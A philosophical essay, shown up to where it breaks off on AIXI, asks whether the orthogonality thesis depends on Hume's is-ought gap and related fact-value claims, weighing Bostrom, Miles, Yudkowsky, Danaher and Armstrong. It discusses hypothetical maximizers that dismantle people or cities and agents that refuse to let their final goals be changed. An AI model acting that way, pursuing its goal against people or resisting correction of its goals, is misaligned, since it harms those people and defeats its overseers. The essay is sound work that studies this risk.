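# Does the orthogonality thesis depend on the fact-value distinction?

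## What the two claims say, and what it would mean for one to rest on the other

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about possible minds. It holds, roughly, that an agent's level of intelligence leaves open what the agent ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its standard statement in 2012. The thesis matters in arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence because, if it is true, a machine could become far more intelligent than any human without coming to care about humans.

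The fact-value distinction is older and much less precise, since philosophers use the name for several claims that separate matters of fact (what is so) from matters of value (what is good, or what someone ought to do). Defenders of the orthogonality thesis sometimes appeal to it. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, lists David Hume's contrast between "is" and "ought" among the arguments for the thesis. But many philosophers reject some form of the distinction, and if the thesis depends on it, their objections also count against the thesis.

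### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He holds that an agent could in principle have almost any combination of the two, including high intelligence and a very odd goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This does not include judging whether an end is worth having. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. If someone takes a night job to pay for a daughter's medicine, the job is an instrumental goal and the daughter's health is presumably a final one. The thesis concerns only final goals. Instrumental goals do vary with intelligence, since a more intelligent agent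 finds different means. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to adopt some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence.

The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, a highly intelligent agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a superintelligence turning first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately dull. Nobody is likely to build such a machine, and making paperclips has none of the emotional pull of curing cancer or winning a war (LessWrong, *paperclip maximizer*). The maximizer need not be hostile to anyone. It might do scientific research or behave charmingly, but only as long as that leads to more paperclips.

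Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal. Having a goal may also require connecting it to the process by which the agent makes decisions, which takes processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. Yudkowsky mentions goals that no intelligence could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. None of these exceptions rules out the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is simple and consistent.

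The orthogonality thesis is that for nearly every pairing of a level of intelligence with a final goal, some possible agent has both. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that engineers might still find it hard to give a superintelligence a particular goal. The thesis doesn't imply that paperclip maximizers are likely, or that the goals of existing intelligent creatures are scattered at random. To refute it, a critic has to show that some large class of pairings is impossible, not just that they are rare or that no sensible company would build such agents.

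Some read the thesis more broadly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes it to assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and objects that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for organisms and may matter a good deal for predicting what AI systems will be like, but it is a claim about how minds evolve, and Bostrom's graph includes minds that did not evolve. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) comes closer to Bostrom's thesis when it describes intelligence and final goals as "logically independent", though it omits his qualifier "more or less".

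Some defenders claim more than logical possibility. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a version he describes as narrower, but it includes the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that some possible agent pursues a given goal, from a strong form, which adds that the agent needs no special twist or defect to pursue it. He asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could work out how to get them at least as well as people who wanted the money. The strong form is easier to attack, because it would be false if a paperclip maximizer could keep pursuing its goal only by lacking the intelligence to see that paperclips are pointless.

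### Four strands of the fact-value distinction

The best-known strand is the is-ought gap, the claim that no "ought" conclusion follows logically from "is" premises alone. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), complained that writers on morality begin with observations about God or human affairs and then move without notice from "is" to "ought". He could not see how the new relation could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". For example, the statement that a certain medicine will stop a child's pain doesn't logically imply that anyone ought to give the child the medicine. The conclusion does follow if we add the premise that people ought to stop children's pain when they can, and assume that somebody can, but the added premise contains an "ought".

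Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant by this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes readings that include a law of logic, a denial that moral judgments state facts, and a remark about the role of feeling in discovering virtue and vice. Charles Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011) makes a good case for the modest reading, on which Hume's point is only that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain what its premises don't. Pigden's *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* points out that logic alone also yields no conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about hedgehogs.

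(The rule needs a small repair. The logician Arthur Prior noticed that a true statement stays true when you tack any alternative on to it with "or". So if the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Pigden's answer is that the "ought" here is idle: put "is a hedgehog" in place of "ought to be shot" and the argument is just as valid. What survives is that no "ought" can do any work in the conclusion unless there was one in the premises.)

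G. E. Moore's argument about the word "good", in *Principia Ethica* (1903), differs from Hume's. Moore held that nobody can define "good" in terms of anything else, such as pleasure, and he called the attempt the naturalistic fallacy. Pigden illustrates the difference with a bachelor named Fritz. You can't infer "Fritz has no wife" from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logic alone; you also need the definition of "bachelor". Hume's point leaves open whether definitions could let people infer an "ought" from an "is" in the same way, and Hume supplied one such definition himself when he defined virtue as whatever quality of mind gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. Moore's argument, if it works, rules out such definitions. People often treat the two arguments as one. For example, *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), a paper on how goals shape the way an agent represents the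 world, moves from Hume's distinction to the conflation of facts and values to the naturalistic fallacy in a single sentence.

Non-factualism about value is the bolder claim that value judgments do not state facts and so are neither true nor false. A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that to tell a man he acted wrongly in stealing some money is to state only that he stole it, with something like a tone of horror added. "Stealing money is wrong" reports no particular theft, so on his view it states nothing at all. Ayer distinguished this from the view that moral judgments report the speaker's feelings. If I say that I am bored, what I say is true or false, but if I show it by my tone and gestures, those are neither, and Ayer thought moral judgments express feelings in this second way.

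Logical positivism, which holds that a statement about the world is meaningful only if experience could verify it, led Ayer to this view. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed a similar theory in the article "The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms" (1937) and then in the book *Ethics and Language* (1944), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. His reasons seem to have differed from Ayer's, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*. Philosophers in this tradition call themselves non-cognitivists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* reports that most of them now hold the negative claims only in a weakened form, and some allow that moral judgments can be true in a thin sense of "true".

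According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs alone cannot move an agent to act; a desire is also required. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, another section of the *Treatise*, Hume gives the example of a merchant who wants to know the total of his accounts with someone. The arithmetic alone does not move him to do anything. He cares about the total because he has debts to pay and goods to buy. Reasoning shows him which causes have which effects, but if he were indifferent to both, this knowledge would not move him to act. Hume himself may not have been a Humean in the modern sense, and *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* concludes that he has no place in the present-day debate.

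Value-free inquiry is the claim that people can establish facts without making value judgments. It is usually attributed to the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued in the early twentieth century that a social scientist can discover facts, including which means lead to which ends, but cannot, as a scientist, tell anyone which ends to choose. Weber allowed that values guide the choice of what to study. The logical positivists drew the line in much the same place. Ayer left the description of people's moral experience to psychology and sociology, and thought that a strictly philosophical treatise on ethics should make no ethical pronouncements. In *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, Lars Bergström (2002) gives the examples "Smoking causes cancer" and "Smoking ought to be made a criminal offence". If inquiry can be value-free, two doctors who disagree about the second sentence can study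 the same patients and agree on the first.

### Holding one strand without the others

Bergström's paper defends the fact-value distinction against Hilary Putnam, the American philosopher who attacked it over several decades. Bergström first identifies five things Putnam might be attacking. He suspects that Putnam wants to reject more than one of them and perhaps all.

| Thesis on Bergström's list | Nearest strand |
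|---|---|
| No statement is both evaluative and factual | None; it concerns how to sort statements |
| Evaluative and factual statements have no logical connection | The is-ought gap |
| Factual statements are true or false independently of any value judgments | Value-free inquiry, though the two can come apart |
| People can settle facts beyond controversy, but not values | Value-free inquiry, in part |
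| Evaluative statements are neither true nor false | Non-factualism about value |

The match is rough in places. Bergström has to narrow the claim about logical connection to get the is-ought gap from it, so that purely factual statements don't entail purely evaluative ones. And a statement being true independently of value judgments is not quite the same as someone finding out that it is true without making value judgments. Values might influence which evidence convinces medical researchers that smoking causes cancer, but smoking causes cancer because of how bodies are built. The Humean theory of motivation isn't on the list.

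Bergström thinks that the distinction consists of the first two theses and doesn't require the rest. The history of the distinction supports him. Moore accepted a division between facts and values, yet he thought that some things really are good and that statements saying so are true. Many moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks of them, could accept the division too. The most striking case is Stevenson, whom Putnam treated as the model defender of the dichotomy. By 1963 Stevenson had written that ethical judgments are either true or false, though he meant this in the thin sense.

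Other combinations are just as coherent. A moral realist can accept the Humean theory of motivation, holding that it is true that theft is wrong and that a thief may believe this and not care. A non-factualist can doubt that scientists get far without value judgments about what counts as a good explanation. So an objection that succeeds against one strand may not affect the other three, and we learn little from an argument that "the fact-value distinction" has collapsed until we know which strand it undermines. Putnam's entanglement view, that factual description and evaluation cannot be fully separated, bears most directly on value-free inquiry.

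### Premise, necessary condition, support, independence

"Rests on" is also vague. Suppose someone argues that the platypus lays eggs because birds lay eggs and the platypus is a bird. The conclusion follows from the premises and is true, even though the platypus is not a bird. A premise is part of a particular argument. If it is false, that argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but other arguments may support the conclusion, or it may be true even if nobody has a good argument for it.

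One claim is a necessary condition of another when the second could not be true without the first. For example, a number must be even to be divisible by four, so an odd number cannot be divisible by four. This relation is much stronger than the others because it is the only one in which refuting the first claim refutes the second.

One claim supports another when it makes the other more likely, or removes a reason for doubting it, without guaranteeing it. Wet streets, for example, support the claim that it has rained. Bostrom treats the Humean theory of motivation as support for the orthogonality thesis in this sense, and denies that it is a necessary condition. Two claims are logically independent when neither the truth nor the falsity of one settles whether the other is true, so all four combinations of true and false are possible. One claim can still support another that is logically independent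 of it. Streets can be wet without rain, and covered streets can stay dry when it rains, but wet streets are still evidence of rain.

The strands themselves provide a worked case. Pigden, in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, takes up a question from the philosopher Frank Snare, who could not see how the is-ought gap was supposed to help non-factualism. An argument in the opposite direction is easy to construct:

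1. In a valid argument, nothing new gets into the conclusion.
2. Moral judgments express feelings or prescribe actions and do not state facts, so moral words always bring in something new.
3. Therefore no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises.

Step 2 of this argument assumes non-factualism, and the argument as written fails without it. But non-factualism is not necessary for the gap, because a moral word that was missing from the premises is new to the argument whether or not it states a fact. Some philosophers have thought that the gap at least supports non-factualism. Pigden reconstructs their reasoning as an inference to the best explanation: the gap exists, and the nature of moral judgments helps to explain why. He replies that the general rule about valid arguments is enough to explain the gap, just as it is for hedgehogs. This seems right, provided that "ought" is an ordinary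 word like "hedgehog" and not a logical word like "and" or "not". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz disputes that "ought" is an ordinary word in this sense.

The same test applies to the orthogonality thesis. If someone infers the thesis from the is-ought gap, and it turns out that an "ought" can be derived from an "is", the thesis loses one of its arguments. To conclude that the thesis is false, a critic has to show that it requires the gap, which means explaining why the ability to derive an "ought" from an "is" would make a superintelligent paperclip maximizer impossible.

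That is harder than it looks, because "this agent wants paperclips" is itself a statement of fact. An observer could gather evidence for it by watching what the agent does or examining how it works. "Paperclips are good" and "the agent ought to make paperclips" are value judgments, but the orthogonality thesis includes neither. Both of Bostrom's axes, intelligence and final goals, describe what agents are like. Hume called the passions "original facts and realities", and Ayer, who denied that moral judgments state anything, accepted that a statement about someone's feelings is true or false in the ordinary way. This is easy to miss because people often call an agent's final goals its "values", which suggests that intelligence belongs on the fact side of the fact-value distinction and goals on the value side.

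Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer has to answer only factual questions, about how many paperclips an action would lead to and which action would lead to a great many, and never needs an opinion about what is good. If he is right, a claim about how "ought" relates to "is" cannot count against the orthogonality thesis unless it is combined with a claim about agents, for instance that nobody could understand what is good without wanting it.

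## The view that the thesis follows from Hume's is-ought gap

An argument from the is-ought gap to the orthogonality thesis also needs a claim about agents. Many people who explain the thesis seem to think such a claim is easy to supply. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes popular debate about superintelligence as siding with Hume. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has given a particularly clear argument from the gap to the thesis.

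(Summaries of the debate sometimes credit Armstrong with such an argument too, but his paper claims less. Armstrong calls the thesis only "analogous" to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. He then sets the dispute over moral realism aside and argues from the kinds of machine that could exist.)

### Miles's argument

Miles was answering comments on an earlier video about a machine that collects stamps and would turn the whole world into stamps if it could. Some viewers objected that a machine this single-minded is too stupid to count as a superintelligence. Others thought that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral reasoning, so nobody needs to worry about it. Miles thinks both groups make the same mistake, and he explains it with the is-ought gap, which he calls Hume's guillotine.

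His example is about wearing a coat. "It is snowing, so it is cold outside" goes from one fact to another. "It is snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" sounds just as ordinary, but it doesn't follow from facts alone. You can add that it is cold and that people who get too cold freeze to death, but however many facts you add, you also need a premise such as "I ought to stay alive".

Miles doesn't number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

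1. An agent's intelligence is its ability to answer "is" questions, such as what the world is like and what would happen if the agent did one thing or another.
2. An agent's goals are "ought" statements.
3. No "ought" statement follows from "is" statements alone.
4. So however well an agent answers "is" questions, the answers do not fix its final goals.
5. So more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

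He ends with a stronger claim, that you can't learn anything about an agent's goals from how intelligent it is. The thesis doesn't imply this. If nearly all superintelligences were kind and a few were not, intelligence would be good evidence of kindness and the thesis could still be true.

Miles treats stupidity in the same way. A belief is stupid if it ignores the evidence, as when someone looks out at a snowman and concludes that the day is warm. An action is stupid only relative to a goal. Going out in the snow without a coat is foolish if you want to sunbathe, but sensible if you have just left a sauna and want to cool down. Instrumental goals can be stupid too. Looking for a pogo stick is a stupid goal for someone who wants to reach a distant town, though perhaps not for someone who wants to have fun. But final goals, he argues, can't be stupid, because there is nothing further to judge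 them against. Collecting stamps seems stupid to us because it is a poor way to get what humans want, and human pursuits would seem stupid to the stamp collector because they produce few stamps.

If this argument works, it is a very good one, because its third step is close to a rule of logic and many moral realists accept that step. A critic could not answer it merely by insisting that there are moral truths. Armstrong remarks that a moral anti-realist, who denies that there are such truths, might find the thesis too obvious to need defending. This may explain some of the argument's appeal. If you already think there are no moral truths for a machine to discover, it will seem obvious that learning more won't give the machine better goals, whether or not the argument is valid.

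### Whether intelligence answers only "is" questions

Miles's own account of intelligence includes an exception. He explains that the machine reasons about facts to answer a single "ought" question, which is what action it should take next. This seems harmless, because for the stamp collector "Which action should I take?" comes down to "Which action would lead to the most stamps?", which is a question of fact.

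It is less clearly harmless when the agent has to work out how to choose. In the discussion under a draft of Armstrong's paper, one reader pointed out that looking for a better decision theory (a rule for getting from beliefs and goals to actions) and asking which final goals to have are both "ought" questions, and that success at both might depend on a single "philosophical ability". Perhaps a machine needs this ability to improve itself past a certain point, and perhaps the same ability leads every machine that has it to the same goal. Someone in the thread replied by replacing "philosophical ability" with "mathematical ability" and asking why anyone would believe the result. Armstrong granted that he could not rule the possibility out, and said he meant only to show that it was very unlikely.

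The reader relied mostly on a correlation, which is weak evidence about all possible minds. Humans improve their decision rules through philosophy and also tend to choose their goals that way, while animals and existing narrow AI systems do neither. An agent with the settled goal of collecting stamps can often test a decision rule by asking whether it would lead to more stamps. But the claim that intelligence consists of answering factual questions is still substantial, whether or not those questions are themselves free of value, and the is-ought gap doesn't establish it.

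### Goals are not statements

The claim that goals are "ought" statements has a more serious problem. A goal is a state of an agent, not a statement, so it can't be the premise or conclusion of an argument. Many smokers believe that they ought to stop and want a cigarette anyway. The stamp collector may have no opinion about what ought to exist and still collect stamps. Miles hedges by saying only that goals "can be thought of as" ought statements. But the is-ought gap is a rule about arguments, so it restricts an agent's goals only if the agent gets them by argument.

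The is-ought gap could perhaps constrain the goals of some agents. A machine's goals might be the sentences on an internal list of "ought" statements, to which it adds only what it can validly deduce from the list and the facts it knows. If the list starts out empty, no amount of learning will put a usable goal on it. If it starts with "There ought to be as many paperclips as possible", learning more facts will add only ways of making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so this design would be enough to support it if the machine could also be highly intelligent. Critics of the thesis deny that it could, and the is-ought gap can't settle whether they are right.

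The is-ought gap fits better in an argument for a different conclusion. In *The Specification Trap*, first posted in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) argues that data about people's behavior cannot settle what an AI ought to value, because the same recorded choice might express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. That "ought" concerns the goals people should give an AI, and the conclusion leaves open which goals an intelligent agent could have.

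Miles's claim that final goals can't be stupid goes back to a different part of Hume's philosophy. Hume imagines seeing a fruit at a distance. He might wrongly expect it to taste good, or choose a bad way of reaching it, but he insists that he can't make any other kind of error. If every error is about what things are like or how to get them, then wanting something, with no false belief about it, isn't an error. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of technical research, also uses this part of Hume's philosophy to explain the orthogonality thesis. It cites his view that reason is the slave of passion, and infers that an AI would use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless".

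Someone can accept the is-ought gap without accepting that final goals can't be stupid. A philosopher with views like Moore's could agree that no fact about paperclips entails that they are a poor thing to live for, and still think that any sensible person can see that they are. Miles would presumably reply that this kind of good sense isn't part of what he means by intelligence. That is a fair reply, although others dispute his definition. But then the claim that final goals can't be stupid follows from how he uses the word "stupid", not from the is-ought gap.

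### Learning something and coming to want something

Even if goals did behave like "ought" statements, Miles would still have to get from a claim about what follows logically to a claim about what an agent will end up wanting. People acquire many beliefs that do not follow from anything they believed before, as when someone who has never heard of hedgehogs finds one in a garden. Wants can also change without a deduction. A woman who visits a friend in hospital may come to care about the old man in the next bed.

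Hume himself allowed that reason can excite a passion by showing us that a suitable object for it exists. A reader's comment under the Oxford University Press article gives an example. If you want to drink a glass of what you think is gin and then learn that it is gasoline, you no longer want to drink it. This doesn't quite show that learning can change a final goal, because the drinker may have wanted a pleasant evening all along and seen drinking from that glass only as a means to it.

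The article itself goes further, suggesting that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that this knowledge might reliably lead every rational agent to abandon its previous inclinations. The article offers no evidence that this would happen, but the suggestion is consistent with the is-ought gap, because the agents could change without inferring an "ought" from an "is". So someone could accept the is-ought gap and still reject the orthogonality thesis.

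To rule this out, a defender needs some reason to think that learning would leave at least some agents' goals unchanged. Miles asks how good a machine would have to be at working out how to get stamps before it gave up that goal and started feeding the hungry instead. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked the same about chess computers. It's a good question because it makes us notice that we can't see how the change would happen, but it doesn't rely on any rule about "ought".

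Miles also compares changing your own final goals to taking a pill that would make you want to murder your children, which is a terrible idea judged by the goals you have now. Dung similarly argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a paperclip maximizer might be able to reconsider its goal but would normally have no motive to change it, since the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Dung considers the objection that humans regularly revise their final goals. One reply is that human final goals may really be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Another is that goals may be independent of reasoning in AI systems even if they are not in humans.

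The reply about basic drives is hard to believe. People have starved themselves for political causes, and saying that food was their final goal doesn't help us understand them. The reply about AI systems is better, because the thesis requires only that some possible agents have goals that don't change. But the pill comparison covers only changes that an agent chooses. The woman in the hospital did not choose to start caring about the old man, and a paperclip maximizer might have to guard against changes of that kind.

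Dung holds that to undermine the thesis, a critic must show that certain final goals are a precondition for having or learning certain abilities. A link in the other direction, from great ability to good goals, would seem to undermine the thesis just as much, but only if it held for every possible mind. Examples of humans who learned something and became kinder can't establish that, however many there are.

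A few pages before the famous passage on "is" and "ought", Hume offers a more promising argument, because it is about minds, as an argument for the orthogonality thesis has to be. He writes that it is one thing to know virtue and another to "conform the will to it". Anyone who thinks that right and wrong bind every rational mind must show that the two are necessarily connected, however much the minds differ in other ways. Hume thought that nobody could prove this in advance of experience, because things considered in themselves appear "entirely loose and independent of each other". If he is right, a mind could without contradiction know a great deal about virtue and want only paperclips, and Bostrom claims only that such a mind is logically possible. Some philosophers would deny that moral knowledge and the will are separate in this way.

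### Yudkowsky's weaker premise

Yudkowsky's article on the thesis, which he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, avoids most of these problems by asking less of Hume. He observes that "ought" statements put things in order. "It's better to go outside than stay inside" ranks going outside above staying inside, and he gives this "better than" ordering its own symbol, a less-than sign with a small V:

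staying inside <ᵥ going outside

Words like "preferred", "good" and "prudent" also invoke the ordering, whereas "It is sunny outside" does not. Yudkowsky leaves open what sort of thing the ordering is and whether anyone could derive statements about it from facts alone, which is what Hume doubted. He argues that the thesis needs only "a much weaker version of Hume's thesis", which is that an agent can answer some questions that don't mention <ᵥ by making observations and considering other facts that don't mention it. Whether it is better to go outside may depend on whether it is sunny, but you can find out whether it is sunny by looking out of the window, without any opinion about what is better.

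This reverses Hume's claim. Miles's argument requires that values can't be derived from facts, while Yudkowsky's requires that facts can be derived without values. If a philosopher validly derived an "ought" from an "is", Miles would lose a premise, but Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer could ignore the derivation and keep counting paperclips.

Calling Yudkowsky's premise a "weaker version" of Hume's is therefore a little misleading. The is-ought gap could hold even if nobody could establish any fact without making value judgments, so Yudkowsky's premise doesn't follow from Hume's. It is closer to the claim that inquiry can be value-free, and Putnam's objections to that claim bear on it.

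Yudkowsky raises the difficulty that an agent with limited resources has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about, and this choice seems to need an ordering. He answers that science can be an instrumental goal, so the maximizer needs no separate desire for knowledge as long as it understands at least as well as we do which investigations will be useful for making paperclips.

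Yudkowsky also asks whether arguments of this kind prove too much. In a crude version, whenever a mind judges that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, some operation inside it produces that judgment, and a different mind could contain an operation that produces the opposite one. The same is true of the judgment that 2 + 2 = 4. So the crude argument gives us no more reason to expect a brilliant mind that prefers paperclips than a brilliant mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect a mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 to have other defects. He concludes that, to a skeptic, the argument would support only a very weak form of the thesis.

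He suggests the difference is that there is no tiny "better than" among the quarks, so a designer can vary what a mind prefers without affecting its predictions about quarks. The argument doesn't require moral realism to be false, although the remark about quarks sounds like a denial of it. A paperclip maximizer that thought 2 + 2 = 5 would miscount when it put two paperclips in a box with two others, but ranking paperclips above a cure for cancer wouldn't make it miscount anything, even if there is a true ranking that puts the cure first.

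### What a paperclip maximizer computes

Yudkowsky gives two readings of how this applies to the paperclip maximizer. On the simpler reading, the maximizer ranks options by the ordering "makes more paperclips than", which has the same role in its reasoning that <ᵥ has in ours. It works out the facts as well as anyone and then does whatever ranks highest in that ordering. When it takes a person apart for materials, it is following its own ordering and has not concluded that the person has little value under <ᵥ.

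This raises the question of whether such an intelligent maximizer would see that our ordering is better justified than its own. Yudkowsky considers answering that "better justified" relies on another ordering, one that ranks orderings, and that the maximizer could have its own version of that too. He is wary of this answer because it makes the maximizer sound like an opponent in a moral debate, as attached to its standards of justification as we are to ours. We could then ask which standards are better justified, and so on.

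On what he calls the deeper reading, there is no debate, because the maximizer deals only with factual questions about which actions lead to how many paperclips, and makes no judgment about what is better that could conflict with ours. It evaluates changes to its own program in the same way, by how many paperclips the new program would lead to and not by whether it is justified.

This account is still incomplete, because a forecaster might answer the same questions every day and never make a paperclip. Unlike the forecaster, the maximizer carries out the course of action it finds, and carrying out an action is not answering a question. Yudkowsky allows for this when he writes of an agent "whose nature is just to output actions" that lead to many paperclips. The maximizer's goal lies in this link between its answers and its actions, not in any statement it accepts, so it is a mistake to think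 of goals as "ought" statements.

It also follows that nobody can learn about right and wrong by watching a paperclip maximizer. Suppose a superintelligent maximizer rewrites its program a thousand times and dismantles a city, keeping the same goal throughout. An observer could learn that the city contained useful materials and that the new programs were good at making paperclips, but couldn't conclude that making paperclips is as well justified as helping people, because the maximizer never considered whether it was. Armstrong points out that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die. Nor does anybody take the missile's behavior as evidence that killing them is permissible.

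For this reason the orthogonality thesis does not support moral relativism, which Yudkowsky describes as the claim that all moralities are on an equally uncertain footing. Even if relativism were true, he argues, we could not learn this from a maximizer's behavior. To argue from the thesis to relativism, one would have to add that every mind that understands a genuine moral truth must be won over by it, and Yudkowsky thinks that this form of moral internalism conflicts with the thesis. Similarly, if engineers built a superintelligence that looked after people, and it did so only by working out which actions would make them better off, moral realists could not cite its behavior as evidence that looking after people is right.

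## The view that the thesis stands without the fact-value distinction

Yudkowsky relies less on Hume than Miles does, and Bostrom tries not to rely on him at all. The only part of the fact-value distinction Bostrom discusses is the Humean theory of motivation, and he writes that the orthogonality thesis "does not presuppose it".

The Humean theory supports the thesis by blocking an objection. The objection is that every sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that suffering is bad, and that this belief always moves those who hold it to prevent suffering, so no sufficiently intelligent agent could care only about paperclips. If the Humean theory is true, this objection fails, because a belief about suffering can't move an agent that has no relevant desire. But many philosophers think the Humean theory is false, so Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be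 true even if they are right.

### Overriding desires, missing beliefs and alien minds

An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. A man may believe that he ought to help his sister move house, and perhaps this belief motivates him a little, independently of any desire. If he badly wants to watch the cup final, he will stay at home anyway. Similarly, a superintelligence's moral beliefs could motivate it somewhat, but it would still make paperclips if it wanted them enough.

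A reader in *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 discussion from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thought this was "splitting hairs". The reader argued that the strength of a motive is always relative to other motives, so an agent whose desires override its motivating beliefs is just an agent whose beliefs motivate it weakly. The Humean theory would then be false, but close enough to true that the difference wouldn't matter. This is right about any one agent, but the Humean theory is about all agents, and Bostrom needs only some whose desires override their moral beliefs. If moral beliefs alone governed the conduct of every human who ever lived, the theory would be badly wrong, but a machine whose desire for paperclips was stronger than its moral beliefs could still be possible.

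John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, raises a harder objection. If moral beliefs motivate at all, he expects them to motivate very strongly, because a moral belief is supposed to give you a decisive reason to act. One can reply that a decisive reason isn't always a strong motive. Many gamblers, for example, have a decisive reason to stop but keep gambling. The original argument also has a small gap. An agent whose moral beliefs move it a little cares a little about something besides paperclips, so it isn't quite a paperclip maximizer, though it would behave like one nearly all the time.

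Bostrom also suggests that a highly intelligent agent may lack the motivating beliefs. Danaher at first found this puzzling, because he took having accurate beliefs to be part of being intelligent. In a later assessment, which *Superintelligence 9* quotes, he took the suggestion more seriously. Bostrom defines intelligence by whether an agent gets what it wants, and an agent might manage that without true beliefs on every subject. Danaher thought it hard to refute the claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs about morality, even though people who build AI systems would presumably try to give them true beliefs.

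Later in his paper, Bostrom explains why such beliefs might be missing. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would understand them, and that fully understanding them always moves an agent to act. Even so, an agent might lack some faculty that this understanding requires and still be excellent at prediction and planning, just as someone tone-deaf from birth can be a first-rate acoustic engineer. Bostrom gives a similar answer about Derek Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

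Some forum readers have objected that this narrows the thesis. To turn people into paperclips against their will, a machine has to predict what they will do, and people act partly on their morals. So perhaps a machine that can't understand moral facts could excel only at goals that have little to do with people, such as counting grains of sand on a remote beach. The thesis would then fail for goals that involve people, which are the ones that matter to us.

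But to predict people, a machine has to know what they believe about right and wrong, which is not the same as knowing what is right. A historian can work out what a witch-finder would have done next from his beliefs about witches, even though those beliefs were false. The objection is stronger if moral facts themselves help explain what people do, as some moral realists think. They might say that people revolted against slavery partly because it was unjust. Even then, a machine could presumably predict the revolts from the whippings and the separated families, without having the concept of injustice.

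Another reader objected to Bostrom's remark that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. The reader argued that the thesis covers more or less any level of intelligence, so it should also cover a superintelligence that is fully instrumentally rational. This seems fair, though an agent could lack a moral faculty and still be fully instrumentally rational.

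Finally, Bostrom imagines a powerful "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. We could learn little about such a system from a theory of beliefs and desires, whether true or false. Bostrom adds that this helps only if someone could build the system to pursue any given final goal. Danaher rightly complains that this condition is much the same as the thesis itself. We have no more reason to expect that an alien mind would accept any given goal than that a familiar one would.

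Danaher also points out that Bostrom never gives a formal argument that intelligence and final goals vary independently. Bostrom answers objections, and if his answers work, they show that one argument against the thesis fails. A positive argument would have to show that the agents in question could exist.

### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

Armstrong tries to defend the thesis without relying on metaethics, because philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He thinks the question of which motivations people could put into a machine is mainly empirical. He also narrows the thesis to the claim that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any goal, since any agent can be made less intelligent. His exceptions are much like Bostrom's, but he also excludes goals too complicated for any agent to have, such as one that would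 take five planets' worth of material to describe.

On his informal definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is one of its goals. The definition doesn't mention what is good or what anyone ought to do.

His main theoretical example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a number called a reward, and acts again. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might come to surpass humans, explains how it chooses. In outline:

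1. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate, each with its own rule for giving out rewards. It starts by treating simpler worlds as exponentially more probable than complicated ones.
2. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities, so that worlds that predicted badly count for less.
3. It works out how much total reward each possible course of action would bring, averaged over all the worlds by their probabilities, and takes the first step of the best one.

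Hutter and Shane Legg turned this into a definition of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward in every computable world, added up with more weight on the simple ones:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's way of acting, μ is a world together with its reward rule, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. No agent can score higher than AIXI.

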